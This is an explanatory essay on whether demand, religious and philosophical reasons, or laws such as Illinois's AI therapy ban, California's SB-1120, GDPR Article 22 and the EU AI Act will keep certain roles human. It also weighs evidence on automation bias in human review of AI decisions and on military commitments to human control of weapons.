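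*Valuing AI Art* (2026) describes a planned experiment, with ethics approval from Newcastle University, in which British adults will bid for art prints and for mugs with haikus on them, made either by humans or by AI. Separate groups will first help select items whose origin people can't detect, and match the human and AI versions of each product by how much people would pay without knowing the source. In the auction, each bidder will have £12 and know who or what made the items. The highest of four bidders will win and pay the second-highest bid, so it makes sense to bid exactly what the item is worth to you.

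However, each bidder in this design sees only human work or only AI work. If people reward human art mainly when they compare it with AI art, as the Columbia result suggests, the auctions could show a small premium even among people who would choose the human print if they saw both.

### Proof of provenance

A human premium also depends on buyers being able to tell human work from machine work, and with pictures they mostly can't. In a test that preceded *Valuing AI Art*, run by the same researchers, people estimated the chance that each image was human-made. Their estimates were off by about 44 percentage points on average, compared with 50 for someone who answered "50 percent" every time.

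When buyers can't tell human work from AI work, the premium for human work can disappear even if everyone prefers it. Suppose people would pay $30 for a print by a human and $10 for one by an AI, and sellers describe all their prints as human-made. If that's true of half the prints, a careful buyer would pay about $20 for one. A painter who needs $25 to cover her time stops selling, which lowers the share of human prints and so lowers the price further. Eventually, only AI prints might be left, selling for $10. Economists call this a lemons problem, after the slang for a bad used car.

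The obvious remedy is to label AI-generated books. Abel and Johnson note that online retailers have started to require this, though at the time nobody had studied how the labels affect sales. But the rule relies on sellers, who may lose money by admitting that AI wrote a book. Dishonest sellers will leave the label off, so a missing label doesn't prove that a person wrote the book.

A certificate for human-made work would face the same difficulty unless somebody checked how the work was made, which even careful people find hard. *Valuing AI Art* collected human pictures by asking art students to submit their own work, made authorship a condition of entry, and excluded anything that turned up in a reverse image search. Such a search finds pictures that are already online, but it would miss one that a student had just generated. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew a horror novel over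 concerns that AI had helped to write it, according to ProMarket, so doubts about provenance can remain even after a large publisher has chosen and edited a book.

Labels also work badly when AI did only part of the work. The Columbia paper *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people marked down art with an AI label even when the AI had only assisted a human artist. An illustrator who declares that she used AI for the background could therefore lose most of her premium, which gives her a reason not to disclose it. The Columbia researchers also found that people gave such an artist more credit after seeing what AI produced alone, so she might do better to show her work beside an image made only by AI.

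Someone who works in front of the customer doesn't need a certificate to prove they are human. A concert audience can see the violinist, and a parent can meet the childminder. Customers can't see who did the work when it arrives through a screen or a speaker, such as a recorded song or counselling by text message. If proof remains hard to get, the human premium may last much longer for live concerts than for recordings.

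### Performance and care compared

The evidence from surveys, experiments and markets is most consistent for live performance. Friis and Riley's respondents put athletes among the occupations most clearly off-limits to AI, and spectators pay to watch people, as they do in chess. The experiments don't contradict this, but they mostly concern pictures, songs and text, which buyers receive as finished products without the maker present.

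For finished products, the market evidence is much less favourable to humans. Waikar (2025) reports in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* that when AI-generated images arrived on a popular image platform, sales rose and human creators lost ground. Someone who needs a picture for a sales brochure probably just wants the picture and has no reason to pay more because a human made it. This is compatible with the survey in which people said that artists' work should stay human, because "artist" covers both the person who paints a family's portrait and the person who supplies pictures for brochures.

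People state at least as strong a preference for humans in care work, but there is much less evidence of what they would pay for it. Childcare workers and therapists come close to the top of Friis and Riley's scale, and an AI carer for an elderly parent is among the less acceptable uses in the Eriksson ratings. The payment experiments sold T-shirts, prints and the end of a story, but not care. This is particularly awkward for Imas, who told Fortune that art and performers are "red herrings" and that his argument is really about people such as nurses, teachers and baristas (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason for hope*).

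Imas's main example from the market is Starbucks. The machinery to make coffee with far fewer staff has existed for years, and the company cut workers and automated more of the process. It then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each shop. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said customers were staying longer because of handwritten notes on the cups, ceramic mugs and better seats. But mugs and seats don't require a human, and the company changed everything at once, so it's hard to say how much the baristas contributed. Customers were also comparing a well-staffed café with a badly staffed one, so the example doesn't show whether they would choose a friendly barista over a machine that served better coffee for half the price.

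Columbia Business School's *Why AI Art Leaves Us Unimpressed* describes an experiment in which viewers saw artworks showing people in hardship, such as survivors of natural disasters. Those who thought an AI had made the picture felt less empathy for the people in it, and in some cases gave less to charity afterwards. This suggests that a machine's involvement can weaken people's emotional response. But the finding may not apply to patients, because viewers may have doubted that the survivors in an AI picture existed, while patients know their own illness is real.

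Care also differs from performance because someone other than the recipient often chooses it. People buy concert tickets for themselves, but parents choose childcare for a toddler, adult children often arrange care for a frail parent, and an insurer may decide which therapy it will pay for. The person paying may be concerned mostly with safety and cost, while the person receiving the care wants company. The patient's strong preference for a human then creates no demand for human carers unless the payer shares it. Conversely, a daughter who would happily use a chatbot herself might feel guilty about leaving her father with one and choose a human carer for him.

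People could most easily reveal whether they prefer a human in therapy, since chatbots already offer conversation at any hour for little or no money. The most informative choices would be those of people who can find and afford a human therapist and know that the AI is at least as good. The number of people who confide in a chatbot doesn't measure this preference by itself, because some of them can't afford a therapist or want to talk at three in the morning, when they have no human alternative.

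## Why might a role require a human being?

In Catholic teaching, only a priest can absolve sins, so a Catholic who confesses to a chatbot is not absolved, however good its advice and whichever confessor they would have preferred. By contrast, a client who takes their troubles to a chatbot instead of a therapist still gets whatever help it can give, and can judge whether a therapist would have done better.

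### Acts that count only from the right person

Some acts exist only because an institution recognises them, and its rules specify who can perform them. Twelve people who watch a trial on television and agree that the defendant is guilty haven't convicted anyone, even if they paid closer attention than the jury. A legislator's aide may know how her employer would vote, but she can't cast the vote.

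In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin imagines walking up to a new ship, smashing a bottle against it and announcing its name, although somebody else has the job of naming it. The ship still has no name even though he has performed the whole ceremony, and Austin calls this kind of failed attempt a "misfire". A machine that copied a juror's or a legislator's words perfectly would misfire in the same way. It would lack standing, which better technology can't supply because standing isn't a skill.

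The rules exclude machines for different reasons. Suppose a man who was never ordained poses as a parish priest. In Catholic teaching, his Masses are invalid because only a priest can consecrate the bread and wine. But his baptisms are valid, because anyone can baptise by using water and the right words and intending to do what the Church does. A robot couldn't say Mass because it doesn't hold the office. Whether it could baptise depends on whether it can intend anything and whether "anyone" includes machines.

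Institutions can change such rules. Until the Church of England ordained its first women priests in 1994, it didn't recognise a Eucharist celebrated by a woman, however perfectly she said the words. Afterwards it recognised one celebrated by an ordained woman, although women's abilities hadn't changed. A church or a parliament could in principle admit machines by the same kind of decision. But a church that traces its rule to God may think it has no power to change it. Also in 1994, Pope John Paul II declared that the Catholic Church had no authority to ordain women.

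### Religious teaching about machines

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by two Vatican departments that Pope Francis approved, sets out the Catholic Church's view of AI. It has sections on work, healthcare, education and war but none on whether a machine could serve as a priest, though its view of human beings suggests that one couldn't. The Vatican holds that only a human is truly a moral agent, someone who decides freely and accepts the consequences. It also holds that AI can simulate empathy but can't feel it, because emotions involve the whole person, including the body.

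Most of the reasons for requiring a human don't depend on AI performing badly. The Vatican accepts that AI often rivals or surpasses people at producing things like text and images. It also writes in a footnote that even a future AI that appeared truly intelligent would remain "functional in nature", although its main text says only that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which might suggest that better technology could. On the footnote's view, a machine could do everything a priest visibly does and still not be the same kind of being as a priest.

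The note also warns against idolatry. People who turn to AI as something greater than themselves risk making it a substitute for God. AI may be more tempting than the idols in the Bible because it can speak, or seem to.

Francis's successor, Leo XIV (2026), addressed priests more directly in *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*, asking them to resist the temptation to use AI to prepare homilies, the sermons they give at Mass. He compared the brain to a muscle that dies without exercise, but priests could exercise theirs on other work and leave the homily to a machine. His main reason is that a true homily shares the faith, which AI "will never be able to" do. Parishioners, he said, want to see the priest's own experience of having known and loved Christ. This argument would hold even if AI wrote better sermons than priests do.

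However, Leo was giving advice. A priest who ignores it and reads out a text written by an AI still celebrates a valid Mass. He also keeps his office, even though the AI does part of his work.

Some Catholics want to use AI to spread their religion. At a forum in Rome in November 2025, a workshop on building Catholic AI drew about half the participants, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope Leo XIV urges Catholic technologists to spread the Gospel with AI* (2025). One Catholic developer said AI could help impart the truth of the faith, but that there was also "the pastoral, human dimension". Participants kept returning to the problem of getting people from a screen into a parish.

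A version of this question arose in Jewish law long before computers. Certain communal prayers require a quorum of ten adults, and Zvi Ashkenazi, a rabbi whose rulings were published in 1712, considered whether an artificial man brought to life by mystical means could be one of the ten. He concluded that it couldn't. His ruling reserves for humans the role of an ordinary worshipper, who needs only to be present.

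### Robot preachers

Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto more than 400 years old, took a different course in 2019 when it introduced Mindar, a preaching robot that looks like the Buddhist deity of mercy. Mindar gives the same 25-minute sermon on the Heart Sutra every time, with audiovisual effects, and turns its head and torso towards different parts of the room as it speaks. A Catholic who took the warning about idolatry seriously might object to the robot's appearance even more than to its preaching.

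Christians have tried robots in smaller roles. BlessU-2 read out blessings in five languages in Wittenberg, Germany, in 2017. SanTO reached Catholics in South America in 2019, with the promise that it would listen to confessions and offer encouragement from the Bible. It couldn't absolve anyone, for the same reason that a chatbot can't.

At Kodaiji, psychologists could study how people respond to a robot in a real place of worship. In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues start from the theory that people learn most readily from those who show they believe what they teach. For example, someone who claims that a blue mushroom is safe is much more convincing if they eat one. Clergy can show their belief through sacrifices such as celibacy, but a robot can't do this because it has nothing to give up.

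For six weeks, the researchers surveyed people leaving either the hall where Mindar preached or the neighbouring building where a human did. They gave each person 1,000 yen (about $8) and let them donate any of it to the temple. They excluded 24 people who had come specially to see Mindar, leaving 398. Eighty percent of those who had heard the human preacher donated something, compared with 68 percent of those who had heard Mindar. The robot had no clear effect on the share who gave away the full amount.

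Visitors weren't assigned to a preacher at random, and 39 percent of Mindar's audience believed in God, compared with 62 percent of the human preacher's. The gap in donations remained when the researchers adjusted for religious beliefs and earlier gifts to the temple. But the preachers also gave different sermons, and adjusting for the visitors' beliefs can't correct for that.

Visitors rated the human preacher only somewhat more credible than Mindar (3.51 versus 3.12 out of 5). The robot's effect on donations was large among people who found the human preacher especially credible and close to zero among those who didn't. This fits the theory, since a temple loses little by replacing a preacher whom people don't believe.

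Jackson and colleagues then ran a better-controlled experiment at a Taoist temple in Singapore. A robot preached on some days and a human on others, in random order, and both gave the same sermon, taken from two chapters of the Tao Te Ching. Each of the 239 visitors in the study received five Singapore dollars (about $3.70) and could donate any of it. The researchers estimated from a statistical model that people who heard the robot gave about 27 percent less. They were also less willing to hand out flyers for the temple. The robot's credibility rating was more than a point lower than the human's on the five-point scale. People who heard the robot also rated the temple itself 0.8 points lower, so the robot may have damaged the temple's reputation.

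This experiment is more convincing than the one in Kyoto, but it lasted only two weeks. The researchers randomised by day but analysed the results as if they had randomised each visitor separately. With at most 14 days in the study, one unusual day could have affected the result more than their analysis accounted for.

In a third study, conducted online, people read a sermon they believed was written by either a human preacher or an AI program. They again found the AI less credible than the human, partly because they thought it lacked a mind that could think and feel. This study comes closest to the situation that worries Leo XIV, in which a priest delivers a sermon written by a machine.

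None of these experiments tested a machine that preached better than a human. Mindar repeated one sermon, and the Singapore robot used the same text as the person. If credibility depends on belief and sacrifice, a more eloquent robot would still be at a disadvantage, but its eloquence might make up for that. A temple might also accept smaller donations if a robot cost much less than a preacher. Even a robot whose preaching doubled the collection at a Catholic church couldn't say Mass, because donations don't determine who is a priest.

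### Why judges might have to be human

The Vatican also applies its view of moral agency to decisions about people. *Antiqua et Nova* urges caution about letting algorithms judge people by their past behaviour, partly because the data may contain society's prejudices and partly because judgment should leave room for mercy and for the hope that people can change. Better data could remove the worry about prejudice, but mercy is harder to automate. Although a machine could easily give shorter sentences to people who seem sorry, a believer might say that nobody had shown them mercy. In August 2026, Leo XIV warned an institute of public administration against entrusting decisions about life to machines, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope applauds institute’s attention to AI*.

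In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas makes a secular case that some roles might require a human. A cancer patient wants the most accurate diagnosis and may not care whether a doctor or a machine makes it. But a defendant sent to prison by a robot judge seems to lose something, even if the sentence is less biased than a human's would have been.

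The defendant loses an explanation. Tasioulas thinks people should be able to understand the reasons for their imprisonment as reasons, and machine learning works so differently from human thought that even full transparency might not provide them. The defendant also loses a judge who can be held accountable for the decision in the way a human can.

Tasioulas's deeper objection is that a machine does not share in human solidarity. He thinks the rule of law depends on reciprocity between fellow citizens. In later work, he traces the solidarity between judge and defendant, who remain equals even when one condemns the other, to their shared rational nature.

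In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the American legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson give a reason for human judgment that doesn't depend on accuracy. They expect the argument that humans catch machines' mistakes to weaken as technology improves. In a democracy, they argue, people who make decisions about others should be subject to such decisions themselves. A juror who convicts someone of fraud today could be on trial for fraud next year. This makes judgment a form of self-rule, in which citizens hold one another to laws that apply to them all. A machine can't take part in this because it can't go to prison.

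For legislators, the corresponding argument is about participation. Tasioulas thinks people value democracy partly for its decisions and partly because taking part affirms them as free and equal citizens. A machine parliament might pass better laws, but citizens would have no part in making them. But he also cites a poll in which 51 percent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some members of parliament with AI.

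### Judging the opinion instead of the judge

Eugene Volokh, another American legal scholar, takes the opposite view in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He would assess a machine judge by the quality of the written opinions in which it explains its decisions. Experts would compare its opinions with those of human judges without knowing which were which. If the machine's opinions were at least as persuasive, Volokh argues, people should be willing to accept it as a judge, whatever goes on inside it.

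People already have to assess human judges mostly by what they produce. Nobody can inspect a judge's mind, and a well-written opinion may leave out the real motive for a decision. Jurors in most common-law trials give no reasons. If a defendant has a right to an intelligible explanation, that right counts against juries at least as much as against a machine that writes a clear 30-page explanation.

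A weakness of Volokh's test is that a persuasive opinion can be wrong. A company that trained its machine to impress the evaluators might produce one that could write persuasive opinions for whatever conclusion it reached. A record of results, such as how many of the machine's convictions were later found to be mistaken, would be better evidence. Such records are hard to collect because many wrongful convictions never come to light.

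### If a machine halved wrongful convictions

Suppose a country's courts convict 200 innocent people a year, and a machine would convict only 100 while convicting just as many guilty people. Keeping human judges and juries would then mean convicting 100 more innocent people every year.

The argument from explanation is the least likely to hold up in this comparison. It depends on what machines can do, and Tasioulas published it in early 2022, before millions of people had got used to machines giving reasons in ordinary language. Those reasons might not reflect how the machine reached its decision, but the same is true of the reasons human judges give.

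Accountability is still, in part, a reason to require a human judge even when a machine is more accurate. Holding judges to account is meant to make them careful, which matters less for a machine that is already more accurate. It is also meant to ensure that somebody answers for each decision. Under the Vatican's note, ultimate responsibility should rest with the people who make decisions using AI, so a minister or a court could answer for the machine's verdicts. But if the official who answers for 5,000 verdicts has read none of them, a defendant may reasonably feel that nobody has taken responsibility for the verdict in his case.

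The objections based on solidarity and role reversal still stand, because neither was about accuracy. Some defenders of role reversal also hope that judges who could themselves be put on trial will be humbler and fairer. That hope depends on results, so the machine's better record would weaken it. The claim about equality would remain, and a committed defender could hold that no number of avoided errors justifies letting a machine condemn a citizen.

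That position is consistent but hard to accept. Courts already put some principles above accuracy, as when they exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally. But those rules mostly protect defendants, at the risk of letting guilty people go. Insisting on a human judge in this example would put innocent defendants in prison for the sake of a principle that is supposed to show them respect.

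If the human process is owed to the defendant, he should be able to decline it, and an innocent person facing 20 years in prison would have good reason to choose the machine. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their argument on self-rule, which belongs to all citizens, so it is harder for one defendant to waive the process. But they would then need to explain why he should bear a risk for everyone else's benefit.

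A court could avoid much of the conflict by convicting only when a human jury and the machine both found the defendant guilty. The jury would decide first, so that it couldn't follow the machine. An innocent person would be convicted only if both made the same mistake, so there would be at most 100 wrongful convictions a year, and probably fewer. Humans would still do all the condemning, because the machine could only prevent convictions. However, more guilty people would go free, because either the jury or the machine could acquit.

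Sentencing is different, because it's less clear what would make a machine better at it. Whether someone committed a burglary has a correct answer, as a diagnosis does, but there may be no correct answer to whether he should serve two years or three. Tasioulas makes this point about bail, which Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat mainly as predicting who will flee or reoffend. He objects that the seriousness of the charge and the effect on the accused's family matter too, and that several decisions may be equally reasonable. In those cases he sees value in leaving the choice to people, although he recognises that similar offenders could then receive different sentences. A machine could still help by ruling out the unreasonable options.

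Even the arguments that survive don't strictly require a human judge. Role reversal requires a judge who could stand trial and has something to lose, and the solidarity Tasioulas describes requires a shared rational nature. If a future AI met those conditions, anyone who still wanted to bar it from judging would need a different argument, such as the Vatican's belief that only humans are moral agents.

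## What work does the law reserve for humans?

Legislatures can reserve work for humans without deciding whether a machine could be a moral agent, or a proper judge or priest. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025 to shield patients from unqualified AI products and to protect the jobs of thousands of human providers, according to the local news site Southern Illinois Now.

Some laws ban AI from a role. Others require a human to make a particular decision, or only to review a machine's decision or hear an appeal against it. Licensing laws, many of them older than modern AI, restrict an occupation to licence holders and allow only people to hold licences. These rules protect very different amounts of paid work, because a law can reserve a decision for a human without reserving the labour that used to go into it.

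### A ban on AI therapists

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from offering therapy to the public in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or engage in "therapeutic communication" with clients, a term that covers almost anything a therapist might say in a session, including reassurance. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The state's licensing regulator, IDFPR, announced the law in *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025).

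AI may still schedule appointments, process bills and keep therapy notes, although clients must consent in writing if it works from a recording or transcript of the session. It may also draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. Suppose a therapist spends 45 minutes with each client and 15 on notes and planning. If AI cuts the 15 minutes to 3, she spends 48 minutes per client instead of 60 and can see a quarter more clients. She still spends 45 minutes with each client because the law requires her to conduct the session herself.

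The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. It doesn't make clear whether a general-purpose chatbot counts as self-help material. If it does, people can still confide in a chatbot instead of seeing a therapist, as long as the chatbot isn't presented as one.

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont and Nevada alongside Illinois. Many states have regulated AI despite President Trump's warning not to, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Associated Press, 2026).

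### A doctor must make the denial

Health insurers in the United States often refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary. California had long allowed only licensed clinicians to refuse on those grounds. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) added a rule about software, which took effect in January 2025, as the lawyers Yoo and Harned explain in *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. An AI tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A competent licensed clinician must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

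The law does not list approving care among the things AI may not do. An insurer might therefore let software approve requests and send only the doubtful ones to a doctor. However, the law also reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, which could include approvals. If software may approve requests, and it approves 90 percent of them, humans would review only the remaining 10 percent.

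The law gives insurers at most five business days after receiving the necessary information to make these decisions in ordinary cases, and at most 72 hours in urgent ones, but it sets no minimum time. A refusal must name the clinician responsible and give the treating doctor that person's direct telephone number or extension, so somebody has to answer for the decision. But an AI system could assemble the file, compare it with the insurer's criteria and draft the explanation before the clinician looked at the case.

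### Review and appeal in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

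An appeal right of this kind can protect very little human work. Suppose a lender's staff used to spend an hour on each of 10,000 loan applications, but software now decides them all under the contract exception. If 2 percent of applicants ask for a human and each request takes half an hour, the staff work 100 hours instead of 10,000.

The EU's Court of Justice has made it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a token human reviewer. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), it ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself be a decision under the article if lenders draw strongly on it. A bank employee's signature on the rejection letter therefore doesn't necessarily take the case outside Article 22.

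Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for screening job applicants or marking exams, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. But the article doesn't generally require anyone to approve each output, so one person could oversee thousands of decisions a day. If a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

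None of these rules apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, which the law firm Cooley summarises. The rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and exams, will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says the start is in 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of system.

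### Licences that only people can hold

The Illinois therapy law also works as a licensing rule. It defines a licensed professional as an "individual" with a valid state licence, and refers elsewhere to an "individual, corporation, or entity", so "individual" must exclude organisations. American courts have read the word similarly in other laws. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that an AI system can't be an inventor under patent law, because the statute requires an inventor to be an individual, which means a human being. French law is more explicit, since Article 1450 of its code of civil procedure allows only a natural person to arbitrate a domestic case.

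A licence determines who may do the work but not how long they must spend on it. An engineer who has to sign the plans for a bridge can sign plans that software drew. Licensing reserves much more work for humans when a second rule sets how many licensed people must be present. American airline regulations require at least two pilots, so a three-hour flight takes at least six hours of pilots' time even if the autopilot does nearly all the flying.

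California similarly requires hospital intensive care units to have at least one licensed nurse for every two patients at all times. A full 20-bed unit therefore needs ten nurses around the clock, or 240 hours of nursing a day. It would still need those hours if AI took over the records, monitoring and medication checks. The rule predates modern AI, but it protects more labour than the state's law on insurers, which mentions AI.

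### From 60 minutes to three

Suppose a city's planning officials spend 60 minutes on each permit application, reading the plans, looking up the rules, checking for conflicts and writing a decision. The law requires an official to decide every case. AI then takes over everything up to the decision, and the official reads a one-page summary and approves or rejects the AI's recommendation in 3 minutes.

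| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Official's time per case | 60 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Cases per official in a 40-hour week | 40 | 800 |
| Officials needed for 4,000 cases a week | 100 | 5 |

Each official handles 20 times as many cases, so human time per case falls by 95 percent. The city still obeys the law, because an official decides every application. But it needs 95 fewer officials unless the number of applications grows. To keep all 100 busy, it would have to receive 80,000 applications a week. Faster and cheaper permits might attract more applicants, though probably not 20 times as many.

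Under the rule, the city's five officials still can't decide more than 4,000 cases a week, however fast its computers are. This limit is much looser than before, and the city could loosen it further by shortening the summary.

Cigna, an American insurer, had already gone much further than this before the recent advances in AI. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong, 2023), a joint investigation by the news organisations The Capitol Forum and ProPublica, reported that the company's software flagged claims where the treatment didn't match the diagnoses on an approved list. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna replied that the reviews took place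 after treatment, so they didn't prevent anyone from receiving care, and that the system sped up payment of routine claims.

California's current law would probably rule out a denial made in 1.2 seconds, because nobody can consider a patient's history in that time. Three minutes with a good AI summary might be enough to comply. To argue otherwise, a regulator would have to show that the clinician hadn't really considered the case, which is much harder than counting nurses on a ward.

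### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Even a three-minute review could be useful if the reviewer noticed the machine's mistakes, but the American researcher Ben Green doubts that reviewers do. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), his study of 41 policies, compares them with the evidence on how people use algorithmic advice. It concludes that people mostly can't do what the policies require of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems and to blame the human overseer when something goes wrong. Green would make agencies show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

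An experiment on breast cancer screening supports his doubts. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. The wrong suggestions led even these experts to make many errors that they might well have avoided alone.

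Other evidence is less discouraging. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities used an algorithm to pursue families over childcare benefits, so they may have been unusually wary of algorithms. The experiments also don't rule out that people trust both algorithms and experts too much.

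A reviewer who rarely disagrees with the machine isn't necessarily careless. If the machine is right 99 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer would overrule it in 1 case out of 100. A regulator who sees only the rate of disagreement can't tell this reviewer from one who tries to approve everything but occasionally rejects a case by accident. To tell them apart, the regulator would have to slip in some cases where the machine is known to be wrong, as Dratsch and colleagues did.

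Human review becomes harder to justify as the AI improves. Suppose an official reviews 800 AI recommendations a week, 8 of which are wrong. The official catches 4 of the errors but also wrongly overrules 1 percent of the 792 correct recommendations, which adds about 8 errors. That leaves about 12 errors, compared with 8 if the official had approved everything unread.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. The experiments used systems that are now several years old, and cases where the AI is better have presumably become more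 common since.

A reviewer's average performance can be a misleading measure of their value, because someone who misses small errors might still stop an absurd or catastrophic one. A planning official who wrongly delays eight garages but prevents one building from collapsing has done more good than harm. This suggests reserving human time for high-stakes cases rather than spending the same three minutes on every case.

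### Human control of weapons

Military commitments also leave unclear how much a human has to do. In Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve every strike. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing where and when a drone may hunt for tanks, and let the drone select them. The phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

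In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the Pentagon's rule on human judgment in the use of weapons more precise in its draft of the annual defence bill. The existing directive requires only that weapons be designed to allow human judgment, whereas the draft would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel exercise it. Weapons would need a way for operators to intervene or shut them down, and would have to keep records of how they selected targets. The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets. This ban would protect almost no jobs, since hardly anyone is employed to make launch decisions, but it may be the most important reservation in any of these laws.

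The United States and China have made similar commitments. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi reportedly went further and agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described the meeting to CNBC on 20 November (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

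Bessent described the agreement in two ways that differ greatly in scope. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover every target a drone picks. He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would allow a general to approve an operation and leave the strikes that follow to machines. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

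A wider agreement on lethal autonomous weapons is further away. On 21 November 2026, a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The conference works by consensus, so any member can block a treaty. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones capable of striking targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts.

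Human "involvement" could also shrink in war, as it did at Cigna. If a swarm of drones proposes targets and an operator has four seconds to approve each one, the operator is involved in every strike. Whether the operator controls the strikes depends on what they can see and whether they could realistically refuse in the middle of a battle.

### Where AI has been let in

Some authorities have begun to let AI do work that the law had reserved for humans. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the start-up Doctronic could renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, without a doctor approving each renewal. The state allowed this under a programme that relaxes its rules for experiments with AI. The pilot covered common medicines but excluded riskier ones, such as opioid painkillers. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before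 the AI could act alone.

That check is a fixed amount of work, so if the system issued 100,000 renewals in one class, doctors would have reviewed a quarter of 1 percent of them, plus any cases the AI referred to them. Utah thereby stopped requiring a human signature, at least for a narrow and fairly safe kind of decision, while California was requiring one for denials of care. The two policies are compatible because patients usually want a renewal and nobody wants to be refused treatment by software, although a wrongly renewed prescription can also hurt someone.

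The American Arbitration Association, a private body that settles disputes outside court, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025, but a human still signs the awards. The system began with construction disputes that the parties had agreed to settle on documents alone. It does most of the reading and writing, analysing the claims and drafting an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft and can change it before issuing the award.

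### Which rules protect the work

The rules differ mainly in whether the required human time grows with the amount of work, and whether anyone can shorten it.

| Rule | What a human must do | What happens to human hours as AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot and nurse minimums | Be present throughout | Stay the same for each flight or patient |
| Illinois therapy law | Conduct the session | Fall a little, as AI takes over notes and drafts |
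| California insurance law | Decide each denial | Can fall to minutes per case |
| GDPR appeal right | Respond when someone asks | Remain only for contested cases |
| EU AI Act oversight | Be able to monitor and intervene | Can fall to one person for thousands of cases |

Rules that require someone's presence limit automation most. They can also be wasteful, since an employer may have to pay a person to sit beside a machine that does the job better. A ban on AI in a role limits automation nearly as much if the service consists of time with a person, as therapy does. It would protect far less human work in a role whose product is a document, unless it also barred AI from drafting.

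A law that requires a human to decide gives that person the authority and the blame, but it reserves only as much labour as the decision itself takes. Appeal rights and general duties of oversight reserve even less. These weaker rules can still be worthwhile, because an applicant who receives a wrong decision benefits if a person can overturn it, but they shouldn't count as evidence that the occupation will survive.

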